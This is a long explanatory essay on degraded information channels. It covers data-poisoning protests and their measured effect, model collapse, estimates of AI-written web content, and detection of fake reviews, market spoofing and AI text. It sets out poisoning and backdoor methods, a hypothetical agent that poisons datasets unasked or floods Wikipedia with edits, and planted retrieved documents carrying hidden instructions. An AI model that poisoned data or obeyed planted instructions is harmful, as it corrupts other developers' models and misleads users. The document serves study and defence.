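Some people poison data to defend their own work. Glaze and Nightshade, two programs from the University of Chicago, alter pictures in ways that people barely notice. Glaze is meant to stop AI models from copying an artist's style, and Nightshade is meant to interfere with training on the pictures. *This free font "poisons" AI* (Foley, 2026) describes ShieldFont, a typeface with a similar purpose for text.

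Others want to damage AI models in general. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that gives website owners links to hide in their pages, so that crawlers follow them and collect an almost endless supply of faulty code. The project's founders consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity. A Reddit group about data poisoning gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

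#### Does it work?

Wilkowski is sceptical of the artists' tools and cites research that found such protection easy to get around, for instance by resizing the picture. An artist must choose one form of protection when publishing, while a copier can keep trying new ways to remove it. This is a serious problem for Glaze, because someone who wants to imitate a particular artist has a reason to make the effort. It may matter less for Nightshade, since a company that collects billions of pictures might not try to remove the protection from each one.

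Making a whole model worse is harder than planting a backdoor, because the poison has to compete with everything else in the dataset. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with clean ones of the same design. They measured the relative increase in *perplexity*, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. The increase Δ roughly followed

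Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and *a* are constants that they fitted to the results. Both depended on the size of the model and how long it had trained.

They prove that *a* would normally be 2 if the model responded smoothly to the poison. A fully trained model's settings are already the best for clean data, so small changes to them raise the loss very little. The poison shifts the settings in proportion to ε, and the loss grows with the square of the shift. In their training runs, however, *a* was not a whole number. They suggest that this is because models learn much of what they know from rare examples, and a model that is sensitive to rare examples is also sensitive to poison.

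The effect of a protest depends heavily on the exponent *a*. Suppose that poisoning 10% of a dataset raises perplexity by 20%, an invented figure, and that protesters get 1.5 billion tokens into a dataset of 15 trillion. Their share is 0.01%, a thousand times smaller than 10%. Perplexity then rises by 0.00002% if *a* = 2, by 0.02% if *a* = 1, and by about 0.6% if *a* = 0.5. Even a 0.01% share would require nearly 900,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Poison Fountain's share would be larger if one counted only computer code, but the project still looks unlikely to make models noticeably worse overall. If it has any effect, it will probably be to teach models a few specific errors.

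The Reddit group's best-known success is weak evidence for data poisoning. AdNews reports that DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once said that Donald Trump had died of rabies. An AI search summary can repeat a false post it has just retrieved, so the episode doesn't show that any model learned the claim in training.

#### The case for it and the harm to others

Wilkowski describes an article in The Conversation that defends poisoning as civil disobedience, in the tradition of strikes, boycotts and Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat. The article cites an estimate that generative AI threatens almost 2.5 million jobs in Britain. Artists have little power over the companies that collect their work, and lawsuits are slow and expensive. Poisoning could also deter scraping, because a company has a reason to pay for clean pictures if scraped ones might spoil its model.

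The comparison with Parks is doubtful in one respect, because she broke the rule openly and poison works best if nobody knows where it is. Deterrence doesn't require this secrecy, since an artist can announce that their pictures are altered and give clean copies to anyone with permission.

Hidden poison also harms people who never copied the data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". If Poison Fountain works as intended, its victims will include small businesses whose payroll programs contain bugs that a model learned from it, and the employees those businesses pay incorrectly. Protective tools can have side effects too. If a font protects text by making the underlying characters differ from what appears on the screen, a blind reader's software will probably read out the wrong words.

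Poisoning may also affect developers the protesters don't mean to harm. A university group that downloads a public dataset often can't afford the data filtering and model testing that a large company can. Graf and colleagues note that datasets with published sources and tools are easier to target, and that poison could more easily saturate the data for languages with little text online. The groups that train models for those languages are unlikely to be the companies the protesters have in mind.

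These objections are much stronger against Poison Fountain than against an artist who alters their own pictures. The artist's poison mainly affects developers who use those pictures, and the artist can limit the damage by labeling them. Poison Fountain is designed to reach as many models as possible, so its effects on other people are intended.

### Poisoning by AI agents

An AI agent with accounts on the right sites could do most of what the attackers in these studies do, such as posting comments, editing articles and publishing code. It could also poison a dataset without being asked to. For example, an agent told to improve a carmaker's reputation might post favourable comparisons wherever it could, and these would resemble the brand comparisons that Graf and colleagues used as poison.

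Agents can also make up for poor timing by making many edits. Carlini and colleagues put the average time to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia at two and a half hours, and snapshots are about 365 hours apart on average. A false edit made at a random time therefore has about a 0.7% chance of being live when the snapshot program reaches the article. A person who made 20 such edits would probably get none into the snapshot, but an agent that made 10,000 would get about 70 in on average. Wikipedia would almost certainly block an account that made that many. An agent that made fewer and more plausible edits might do better, since editors would take longer to notice them.

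Maintainers of an established code project review each change before they accept it, but anyone can publish a new repository without review. An agent could publish thousands of them. These repositories would still have to pass any filters a developer applies when collecting data, and those that nobody uses may be easy to exclude.

A poisoned agent could also be used to poison public data. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted would let an attacker run any program on the user's machine. If the user were a programmer, that program might be able to change public code under the user's name.

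The poisoning experiments don't document a real case of an agent poisoning a public dataset. Carlini and colleagues made no edits, Graf and colleagues simulated the automated posting, and the other teams poisoned their own training data. A real case would also be hard to prove, because someone would have to show that an agent made the edit, that the edit reached a training set, and that a model behaved differently as a result. Outsiders can sometimes see the edit, but they usually can't inspect a company's training data. A lack of proven cases would therefore be only weak evidence that agents haven't poisoned a dataset.

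The nearest precedent is the bot-written Wikipedia articles that researchers unknowingly used as training data. But those bots were much simpler than AI agents, and their owners wanted to add articles, not to mislead anyone.

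## AI output returning as training data

The bot-written Wikipedia articles were an early case of machine-written text entering training data, which now happens on a much larger scale. People and AI agents publish text that language models wrote, crawlers copy it, and developers train new models on the copies. Each model reproduces its training data slightly imperfectly, and a new model trained only on that output can't recover what the earlier model left out.

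*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) popularized the term *model collapse* for the resulting decline. The paper distinguishes early collapse, in which models lose information about rare things, from late collapse, in which their output is much less varied and barely resembles the original data.

### The simplest case

Suppose the data are people's heights, which follow a normal distribution with variance σ², and a "model" is an estimate of their average and variance. The first model is fitted to n real heights, and each later model is fitted to n artificial heights generated by the one before it.

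The maximum-likelihood estimates are the values that make the data most probable. For the variance, this is the mean squared distance from the sample's own average x̄:

v = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Distances from the true average would give σ² on average. But x̄ comes from the same n heights, so it lies closer to them than the true average does. The mean squared gap between x̄ and the true average is σ²/n, and v is too low by exactly that amount:

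E(v) = σ² − σ²/n = σ²(1 − 1/n)

The next model learns from data with variance v, so its estimate shrinks by the same factor. After k generations,

E(vₖ) = σ²(1 − 1/n)ᵏ

With 100 heights per generation, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations. With a million heights per generation, losing the same share of the variance would take a million generations.

The 37% is an average over many runs, and a few of them raise it because their variance happens to stay large. In a typical run with n = 100, only about 13% of the original variance remains.

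Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at σ² in every generation. Shumailov and colleagues used this unbiased estimate and proved that the variance still shrinks to zero. It shrinks because random errors multiply across generations. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original, and with n = 100 a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations.

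Rare words tend to disappear when each model is trained on the previous model's output. If a word occurs once in a dataset, there is a 37% chance that it will be missing from a new sample of the same size, and a model that only counts words can never bring it back. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) gives a formula for how long words last. A word that occurs once has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations of training, a word that occurs ten times has an 82% chance, and one that occurs 100 times is almost certain to survive.

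### A language model trained on its own output

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of passages from those articles, and fine-tuned the next generation on the continuations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

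The average results were less dramatic than this example. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that perplexity (lower is better) rose at first, then settled about 12.5–50% above the first model's level. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

Beam search, the method used to generate the text, may also have contributed to the decline. It looks for the most probable continuation, so unusual wording was likely to disappear even if the model had learned it perfectly.

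### Keeping the old data

These experiments mostly discarded the original data after the first generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied what happens if developers keep that data and add each model's output to it. They calculated the effect exactly for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. The table shows the error relative to that of the first model, which learned only from real data.

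| Training data for the nth model | Relative error | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| The previous model's output | n | 10 |
| The previous model's output, but n times as much of it | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | 2.9 |
| The original data and every model's output so far | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² | 1.55 |

In the last row, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's. The nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so its random errors move the result only 1/n as much as they would if it were the only batch, and it adds only 1/n² of the first model's squared error. The calculation assumes that every batch is the same size. If the amount of AI text grew much faster than this, the newest batch would always have a large influence.

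Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on children's stories. Replacing the stories with model output made each generation worse, while adding model output to the stories kept the error steady or reduced it. The error rose faster when the models chose more probable words, which supports the suspicion about beam search.

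However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories. The experiment shows that later models can stay close to the first dataset, but human writing is more varied and may be harder to preserve. In a test with photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly even though the researchers kept all the data, and the generated faces seemed to lose details such as glasses.

### Can a small synthetic share limit progress?

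Keeping the old data stops errors from growing without limit, but AI text might still make additional data less useful. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied a single model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data. For linear regression with a large dataset, the error is roughly

E ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the number of examples, d is the number of weights to learn, σ² is the noise in the data, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how much the synthetic data's underlying pattern differs from the real one. More data reduces the first term but not the second.

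Suppose σ² and c² are both 1, and 10% of the data is synthetic. With 100 examples per weight, the error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Ten times as much data reduces it only to 0.011, whereas with real data alone it would be 0.001.

Dohmatob and colleagues correctly emphasise that even 1% of synthetic data can have this effect, but the second term would then be only 0.0001 and would hardly matter until there were thousands of examples per weight. They also trained small GPT-2 models on stories and found that synthetic text slowed improvement as the dataset grew. They expected progress to level off eventually, but the experiment showed only the slowdown.

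### The assumptions behind the disagreement

Part of the dispute over model collapse is about what the term means. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it counted the increase as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the plateau in the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

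The two papers also differ substantively in how they model synthetic data. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' calculation, the models that generate the synthetic data improve if each generation has more data. Dohmatob and colleagues hold the error in the synthetic data, c², fixed however large the dataset becomes. Both results can be correct, and which one applies to the web depends on whether the errors in AI text shrink as models improve.

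Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a case closer to ordinary web crawling. Each new batch mixes real data with the latest model's output, and the developer keeps everything but can't tell the two apart. For normal distributions, as in the heights example, they proved that the estimates still approach the truth if a fixed share of each batch, however small, is real. The synthetic data creates no permanent error because the model that generates it keeps improving from the real data.

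The improvement can be very slow, though. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, halving the squared error in the estimated average takes about twice as much data, the same as with real data alone. If 90% is synthetic, it takes about 32 times as much.

Even this model covers only a single AI model learning from itself. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes a more realistic situation, in which models unintentionally learn from one another through the web. Mistakes that differ between companies' models may partly cancel out, but more AI text will only make a shared mistake look better supported.

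#### Complete collapse and the loss of rare facts

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that complete collapse is too slow to matter. In a simple model where each generation learns only how often different outcomes occur, the number of generations before only one outcome remains is proportional to the size of the dataset. With the amount of text available today, developers could train trillions of models before noticing that collapse had begun.

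This is a good answer to predictions that AI models will soon become useless, but it doesn't apply to rare facts, which can disappear in one generation. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that models will lose some rare material, and say that nobody knows how much or how quickly. Ordinary tests may not reveal the loss. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to detect synthetic text in training data, notes that models trained on such text can stay fluent while becoming less factually accurate.

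Keeping old data should protect rare facts to some extent, because the pages that mention them remain even as their share of the collection falls. In the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data. If models learn rare facts the way they learn backdoors, adding more text on other subjects need not erase them. A large amount of confident AI text that gets the same facts wrong would be more harmful.

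### How much of the web is AI-written?

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl to estimate the share with text that a model wrote or edited. The estimate is corrected for AI detectors' mistakes.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| All pages | about 24% |
| English only | 32.8% |
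| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Sites with the most important incoming links | 11.6% |
| Sites with the fewest or least important incoming links | 27.5% |

The share was close to zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) also used Common Crawl, but found strong signs of AI authorship in only about 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). Pew counted the pages that one detector flagged, without correcting for those it missed, and may have counted fewer pages that people wrote and a model edited. Visokay and colleagues give a margin of error of less than one percentage point for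 their overall estimate, but their figure for English is three times Pew's, so the real uncertainty must be much larger.

The AI-written share of new pages matters more for future training data than the share of all pages. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship in 35% of the pages in its July sample that were published after ChatGPT's release. That is below the 50% at which learning slows in Turgeman and Tirer's model, but the true share could be above 50% if the detector missed many AI-written pages.

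It isn't clear whether AI's share of new pages is still rising. Research by the company Graphite, cited by Visokay and colleagues, found that AI's share of new English-language articles rose sharply and then stayed about the same from early 2025 to early 2026. If that were true of the whole web, AI's share of all pages would still grow as new pages replaced old ones, but the growth would slow. Visokay and colleagues found instead that it nearly doubled. The difference may arise because articles differ from other pages, such as those of small businesses, or because people are using AI to rewrite existing pages.

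These figures don't show how much AI text ends up in training data, because developers filter what they collect. A developer who prefers well-linked sites will collect less AI text. The figures also include text that a person wrote and a model only polished. Polishing may remove some of the author's style, but the text can still contain facts that were not in any model's training data.

### Synthetic data made on purpose

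Developers also deliberately train models on AI-generated text, often by having a large model write examples for a smaller one. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a recipe for training language models entirely on synthetic data.

Deliberately training on AI output can work because the developer decides what the model writes and what to keep. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of maths problems, and a checking program accepts every correct answer but only 5% of wrong ones. About 97% of the accepted answers are then correct (0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05)). A new model can learn from data that is more accurate than the model that produced it, because the checker has added information.

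Checking works best in subjects like mathematics and programming, where a computer can test an answer. No program can reliably check a claim about a little-known historical event. Keeping only the answers that pass can also reduce variety. A model solves easy problems more often than hard ones, so too many of the accepted answers will be to easy problems unless the developer corrects for this.

### Why models have kept improving

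Models have improved greatly while AI text has spread across the web, which is strong evidence against the most alarming predictions. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this partly to developers' ordinary practice of keeping old data, adding new data and improving their filters. Meta, for example, trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The AI text that developers collect has also improved, because better models wrote it.

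But this doesn't show that AI text on the web is harmless. Developers have also used far more computing power, and nobody can compare today's models with ones trained on the same amount of new human writing. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as an error much larger than the same amount of natural data would have produced. By that definition, a model could be better than its predecessor and still have suffered some collapse.

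### Who bears the cost?

Shumailov and colleagues suggest that developers who collected web text before AI text was common have a "first mover advantage". Schaeffer and colleagues agree that the leading companies already have such data. But newcomers can get much of it too, because Common Crawl has published its web archives since 2008.

Archives collected before AI-generated text became common contain nothing about later events. A developer who wants a model to know about a drug approved in 2025 has to use recent text and separate reliable pages from the rest. Private data is a more lasting advantage than an old archive. Shumailov and colleagues expect records of genuine human interactions with AI systems to become increasingly valuable. Companies with many users can collect these records, but university groups usually can't.

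The people who publish AI text bear little of this burden. A company that has an agent write 10,000 product pages saves money on writers, but every developer who later crawls those pages has to filter them or accept worse data. By the reader-based test, even accurate pages damage the channel if they force developers to spend more to train equally good models. The damage is mainly dilution, although any invented facts are also false signals.

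Problems that the developers fail to fix harm users. Shumailov and colleagues point out that rare events often matter most to marginalised groups. Someone who asks about a common illness will probably notice no difference, because thousands of pages describe it, but someone with a rare disease may depend on facts that only a few pages mention and is unlikely to know if the model has lost them.

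## Detecting a degraded channel

Site owners, exchanges and developers can detect damage that a single reader would miss, because they can examine thousands of entries together. Some want to remove individual bad entries, while others want to know who posted them or how much worse the channel has become. A site that deletes a review needs to be right about that review, but a researcher estimating the share of fake reviews can misjudge many individual reviews and still get the share right, as long as the mistakes are predictable.

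Overload is usually the easiest damage to notice, because an operator can time the delays or, like Gao and Mizrach, count the messages. False entries are harder to find because whoever writes them tries to make them look genuine.

### When half the alarms are wrong

Suppose 1% of a site's reviews are fake, and a detector flags 95% of the fakes and 1% of the genuine reviews. Out of 10,000 reviews, it flags 95 of the 100 fakes and 99 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so only 49% of the flagged reviews are fake. If 30% of the reviews are fake, the same detector flags 2,850 fakes and 70 genuine reviews, and 98% of its flags are right. In general, the share of flags that are right is

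ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of fakes, s is the share of fakes that the detector flags, and f is the share of genuine items it flags.

When fakes are rare, the false alarm rate f matters far more than the detection rate s. In the first example, catching every fake would raise the share of flags that are correct from 49% to only 50%, but cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 91%.

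Only a large test can show that false alarms are this rare. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) tested two commercial AI-text detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human-written texts, and neither flagged any of them. But a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 200, and in the first example only 39% of its flags would be correct.

False alarms also add up when a site judges people instead of single items. If a detector flags 1% of honest reviews at random, an honest customer who has written 100 reviews has a 63% chance of at least one flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that false alarms added up similarly for university applicants, who submit several essays each. GPTZero's false-alarm rate per essay rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use and accepted less confident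 verdicts.

### Spoofing detectors and their missing labels

In *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading*, Tao, Day and colleagues (2020) look for a sudden change in the order book around a trade. If a spoofer has added false sell orders, the book leans towards selling just before the spoofer buys and returns to normal soon afterwards. The method compares the balance of orders before and after each trade with the usual pattern for that stock.

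To measure how often such a method is right, researchers need known examples of spoofing, and there are very few. The order book doesn't record intentions, and cancellation alone is a poor clue. *Detecting Financial Market Manipulation with Statistical Physics Tools* (Li, Polukarov and Ventre, 2023) uses data from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in which traders eventually cancelled about 98.6% of the orders that entered the book. Tao and colleagues add that outsiders usually can't see who placed an order, and that a spoofer can use several brokers and exchanges. Court cases provide a few labelled examples, but a detector trained on them may learn to find only the kinds of spoofing that investigators already catch.

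Li and colleagues got around this by adding invented spoofing orders to real data, and their detector found them. It also flagged suspicious orders already in the data. In one hour during the collapse of the cryptocurrency LUNA in May 2022, the two largest anomalies were more than 120 standard deviations from the average, while the next largest was 18. Both came from a single order to buy 535,665 units, the first when it was placed and the second when it was cancelled 33 seconds later. The order could have been spoofing, or a real buyer could have changed their mind as the price collapsed. The detector can evidently find large orders that are soon cancelled, but nobody knows how many of them were spoofing.

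Researchers can test detectors in a simulated market because they know who is manipulating. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used a search program to design spoofing-like trading that avoided a set of fixed detection rules, and the rules missed it in all 2,400 test sessions. A detector trained on examples caught all 2,400, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, honest market maker. It flagged none of 400 sessions by other honest traders. An exchange that punished every flagged trader would therefore drive away the kind of firm that others rely on to buy and sell. The detector was trained on the same general type of trading it was tested on, so it would probably miss more in a real market.

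Nandi and colleagues point out that a record with no alerts may mean very little. Suppose a broker rejects orders once a trader's total passes some limit, and the detector raises an alert only above a higher limit. The detector will then never raise an alert, even if traders manipulate prices with smaller orders.

### How manipulators and detectors adapt

A manipulator who knows roughly how a detector works can change tactics, and the detector's owner can then retrain it. Wang and Wellman simulated several rounds of this contest in *Market Manipulation*. A program altered a spoofer's orders to resemble an honest market maker's, but changed them as little as possible so that they would still move prices. After each round, the researchers retrained the detector on the altered orders. The table shows the effect on prices relative to the original spoofing.

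| Version of the spoofing | Caught by the existing detector | Caught after retraining | Effect on prices | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 100% | 1.00 | 411 |
| First disguise | Under 1% | 100% | 0.50 | 362 |
| Second disguise | 0% | 100% | 0.30 | 310 |
| Third disguise | 0% | 100% | 0.22 | 303 |

Each disguise got past the existing detector almost every time but also made the spoofing weaker. A trader that made the same genuine trades without false orders earned 324, so from the second disguise on, the spoofer gained nothing from spoofing. A detector can therefore be useful even if manipulators always evade it, because evading it may remove most of the benefit of manipulation.

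The simulation favoured the detector in two ways. Wang and Wellman knew which orders to retrain it on, but a regulator who has just missed a new kind of spoofing would not. The disguising program was also fairly simple, and they accept that a cleverer one might preserve more of the spoofing's effect.

Disguising fake reviews probably weakens their effect much less than disguising false orders does. False orders have to be large or numerous to move a price, which makes them conspicuous, but a five-star rating counts the same whatever the review says.

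### Groups of linked accounts

Fake reviews can be detected by looking at who posted them, which is hard for the sellers who buy them to hide. For *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and colleagues monitored Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, usually by refunding the product's price after a five-star review appeared. They compared about 1,500 products whose sellers bought reviews this way with 2,714 competing products. The sellers who bought reviews all relied on the same limited pool of reviewers, so their products had unusually many reviewers in common.

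A program that used only these connections identified 80% of the products with bought reviews, compared with 56% for one that used only the words of the reviews. But the first program also wrongly flagged 16% of the other products, compared with 7% for the second. If 5% of all products had bought reviews, 21% of the flags based on connections would be correct, compared with 29% of those based on words. A stricter threshold could reduce the false alarms. The stronger argument for using connections is that sellers can't easily change them, since they would have to find new reviewers instead of just rewording the reviews.

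The connections are useful even without a list of known offenders. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the researchers searched 65,000 home and kitchen products for tight clusters and flagged about 1,500. In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) later recovered 92% of known recruited reviewers from public data alone. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products that also appeared in recruitment groups. Some of the other 13 may have been fake too, because nobody can watch every group.

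*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) applied similar reasoning to the code-sharing site GitHub, where users give "stars" to projects they like and developers often use star counts to choose software. Someone who sells fake stars can reuse the same accounts, which links the customers' projects, or discard each account after one job, which leaves many accounts with almost no other activity. The researchers searched for both patterns. To count as reuse, a group of at least 50 accounts had to be linked to at least ten projects, with each project getting stars from at least half of the group within 30 days.

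In a test on a known malware campaign, the method found 81% of the campaign's 847 projects and 76% of its 15,672 accounts. There was no direct way to measure false alarms, but 90% of the projects in the method's final results were no longer on GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 3.5%. These differences suggest that most of the flagged projects were doing something wrong, though not necessarily buying stars.

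Fake accounts also star honest projects to look normal, so a project can have fake stars without having bought any. The method therefore flags only projects where fake stars made up more than half of one month's total and more than 10% of the overall total. Even if 99% of the 18,617 flagged projects had bought stars, about 180 would be wrongly flagged. The paper concludes that its public evidence isn't enough to justify removing a project or account, and that GitHub would usually need private records such as IP addresses.

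### Signs in the text

AI-text detectors are now very accurate on fully AI-generated text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether a person or an AI had written a document. Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 English texts by people. Pangram did about equally well. At that false-alarm rate, 99% of flags would be right even if only 1% of texts were AI-written.

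The false-alarm rate may be higher on recent writing. Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 new articles that Pangram classified as human-written, although some of the flagged articles may have been AI-written. If 1% of texts were AI-written, a 0.5% false-alarm rate would make about a third of the flags wrong.

Detectors do much worse when someone disguises the text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on research abstracts that an AI had rewritten and that were then altered to seem human. The detectors missed more than 96% of them. The study also had an AI lightly edit abstracts from 2013–2015, before anyone could have used a chatbot to write them. The detectors had flagged none of the originals, but after the edits Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Detectors may therefore flag an honest author who asks a model to tidy a paragraph, yet miss a cheat who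 disguises AI-written text.

Some detectors disagree because they define AI text differently. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that had passed through a model as AI prose, including texts in which the model had typically changed only 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only if the editing exceeds a certain amount. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared an earlier version of Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles. Of the 500 that Pangram had labelled AI-written, GPTZero labelled 108 human, but it disagreed on only ten of the 500 that Pangram had labelled human.

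Even a perfect AI-text detector could not reliably identify fake reviews, because people still write many of them and some honest customers use AI to write theirs.

#### Tests for poisoned data

A developer can search a dataset for poisoned data before training, or test the model afterwards. Testing is unreliable if the developer doesn't know what to look for, since ordinary tests missed both the medical misinformation and the agents' backdoors.

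Searching the dataset for poisoned documents is hard because they are so rare. In the gibberish experiment, 250 of them were enough to backdoor the largest model, which trained on the equivalent of about 155 million documents of the same average length. A filter that caught 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean ones would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 155,000 clean ones, so only about one flag in 700 would be correct.

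But a developer can delete everything the filter flags without accusing anyone. This removes 0.1% of the data and leaves 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in that experiment. A false alarm rate too high for judging job applicants may be acceptable for cleaning data. The main difficulty is building a filter that catches 90% of the poisoned documents when they are well written.

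#### Finding the author

Language models can also guess which company's model wrote a text. Desai and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For texts from eight other developers' models, the best results were 35% or lower. Knowing which company's model wrote a fake review does little to identify who ordered it, because millions of people use the same models.

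Claude Fable 5.2 could also identify human authors from memory, without searching the web. It named the writer of 55% of 15,000 anonymous, unpublished reviews for a machine-learning conference, and the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Models were more successful when they had probably seen more of the person's writing. Opus 5.5 did not identify the writer of any of 91 stories by unknown authors.

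Recognising authors by their earlier writing is a poor way to find manipulators, because a throwaway account has no earlier writing to compare. People who have contributed to a forum for years are easy to identify this way, so a site that relied on the method would expose many of its best contributors but few fake ones.

### Provenance

A channel can keep *provenance* instead of looking for signs of fakery. Provenance is a checkable record of who or what made an item and how it was changed. A publisher can sign a file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the publisher signed it and that nobody has altered it since. C2PA, an industry standard, attaches such signed records to pictures and other files.

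Content with a valid signature can still be false. The 2013 White House hoax came from the Associated Press's real account, so a signature that the account added automatically would have been valid. Amazon's "Verified Purchase" badge has the same weakness, because recruited reviewers do buy the products. Overgoor and colleagues estimate that about one in eight of Amazon's verified five-star reviews belongs to a pattern that strongly suggests recruitment. A missing signature also proves little while most honest files are unsigned.

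A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that a developer builds into an AI model's output. In one method for text, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at every step, and the model picks from one half slightly more often. A person who doesn't know the key will use words from that half about 50% of the time. Suppose the model uses them 65% of the time. The table shows how often human text would contain at least as many of these words by chance.

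| Text | Expected preferred words | How often chance produces as many |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words from the model | 130 | Less than once in 50,000 texts |
| 50 words from the model | about 33 | About once in 60 |
| 200 words, half of them rewritten by a person | 115 | About once in 50 |

A watermark is strong evidence of AI authorship in a long text but weak evidence in one as short as a typical product review, and rewriting can weaken it in a text of any length. Even where the law requires developers to mark AI output, someone who runs a downloaded model may be able to turn the watermark off. Like a text detector, a watermark indicates that an AI wrote the text but doesn't show whether the text is accurate.

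Dataset hashes are a narrower form of provenance. They detect files swapped after the dataset's maintainer recorded their hashes, but not files that were already poisoned by then.

### Comparing sources

A reader who gets information from several sources can check them against one another. Anthropic tested how well its models do this. In each test, a model made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, in a world it couldn't see. It depended on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered. Nobody told the model that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

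Anthropic compared the models with two simple strategies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" ignores a scout's reports once two other scouts have contradicted that scout. Newer models closed more of the performance gap between trusting everyone and knowing who lied. In the route-finding task, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% correct as the liar lied more often, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

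Detection is easier in this test than in most real channels in one way, because three of the four scouts were honest and independent. In a real channel, if two websites copy the same false press release and a third contradicts it, a rule that trusts the majority will exclude the accurate site.

A second experiment measured the opposite mistake. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents, who discussed it and voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts each known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups using other models did so in 17–36%. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. When a group chose wrongly, either the agents with decisive facts didn't press them, or the others preferred the apparent consensus.

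Anthropic argues that simply making agents more sceptical would fix one problem and worsen the other. An agent that doubts unusual reports is harder to fool but more likely to dismiss the only correct source. The trade-off doesn't seem to be fixed, though, since Mythos 5 did well in both experiments. It may have been better at judging the reports themselves instead of just counting how many agreed.

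#### Limiting the influence of one document

When a search system retrieves documents for a model, the model normally reads them all together, so one planted document can affect how it interprets the rest or contain hidden instructions that the model follows. The system can reduce this risk by having the model answer from each document separately and then taking the most common answer. If at least six of 11 retrieved documents support the right answer, five planted documents can't change the result.

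This gives little protection on obscure subjects, where planted pages can fill all the places. The system could limit each website to one document, but an attacker can set up many websites, as the Pravda network did.

Voting can also fail when nobody is attacking. Some questions require combining facts from two documents, so no single document gives the answer. If ten old pages list a drug's former dose and one new page lists the corrected dose, voting selects the old dose. A system could give more weight to recent or official pages, but attackers would then have more reason to fake dates and imitate official sites.

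### Measuring the whole channel

A detector that is too inaccurate to judge single items can still measure how common they are. If it flags a share q of all items, and we know its detection rate s and its false-alarm rate f, the true share is

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

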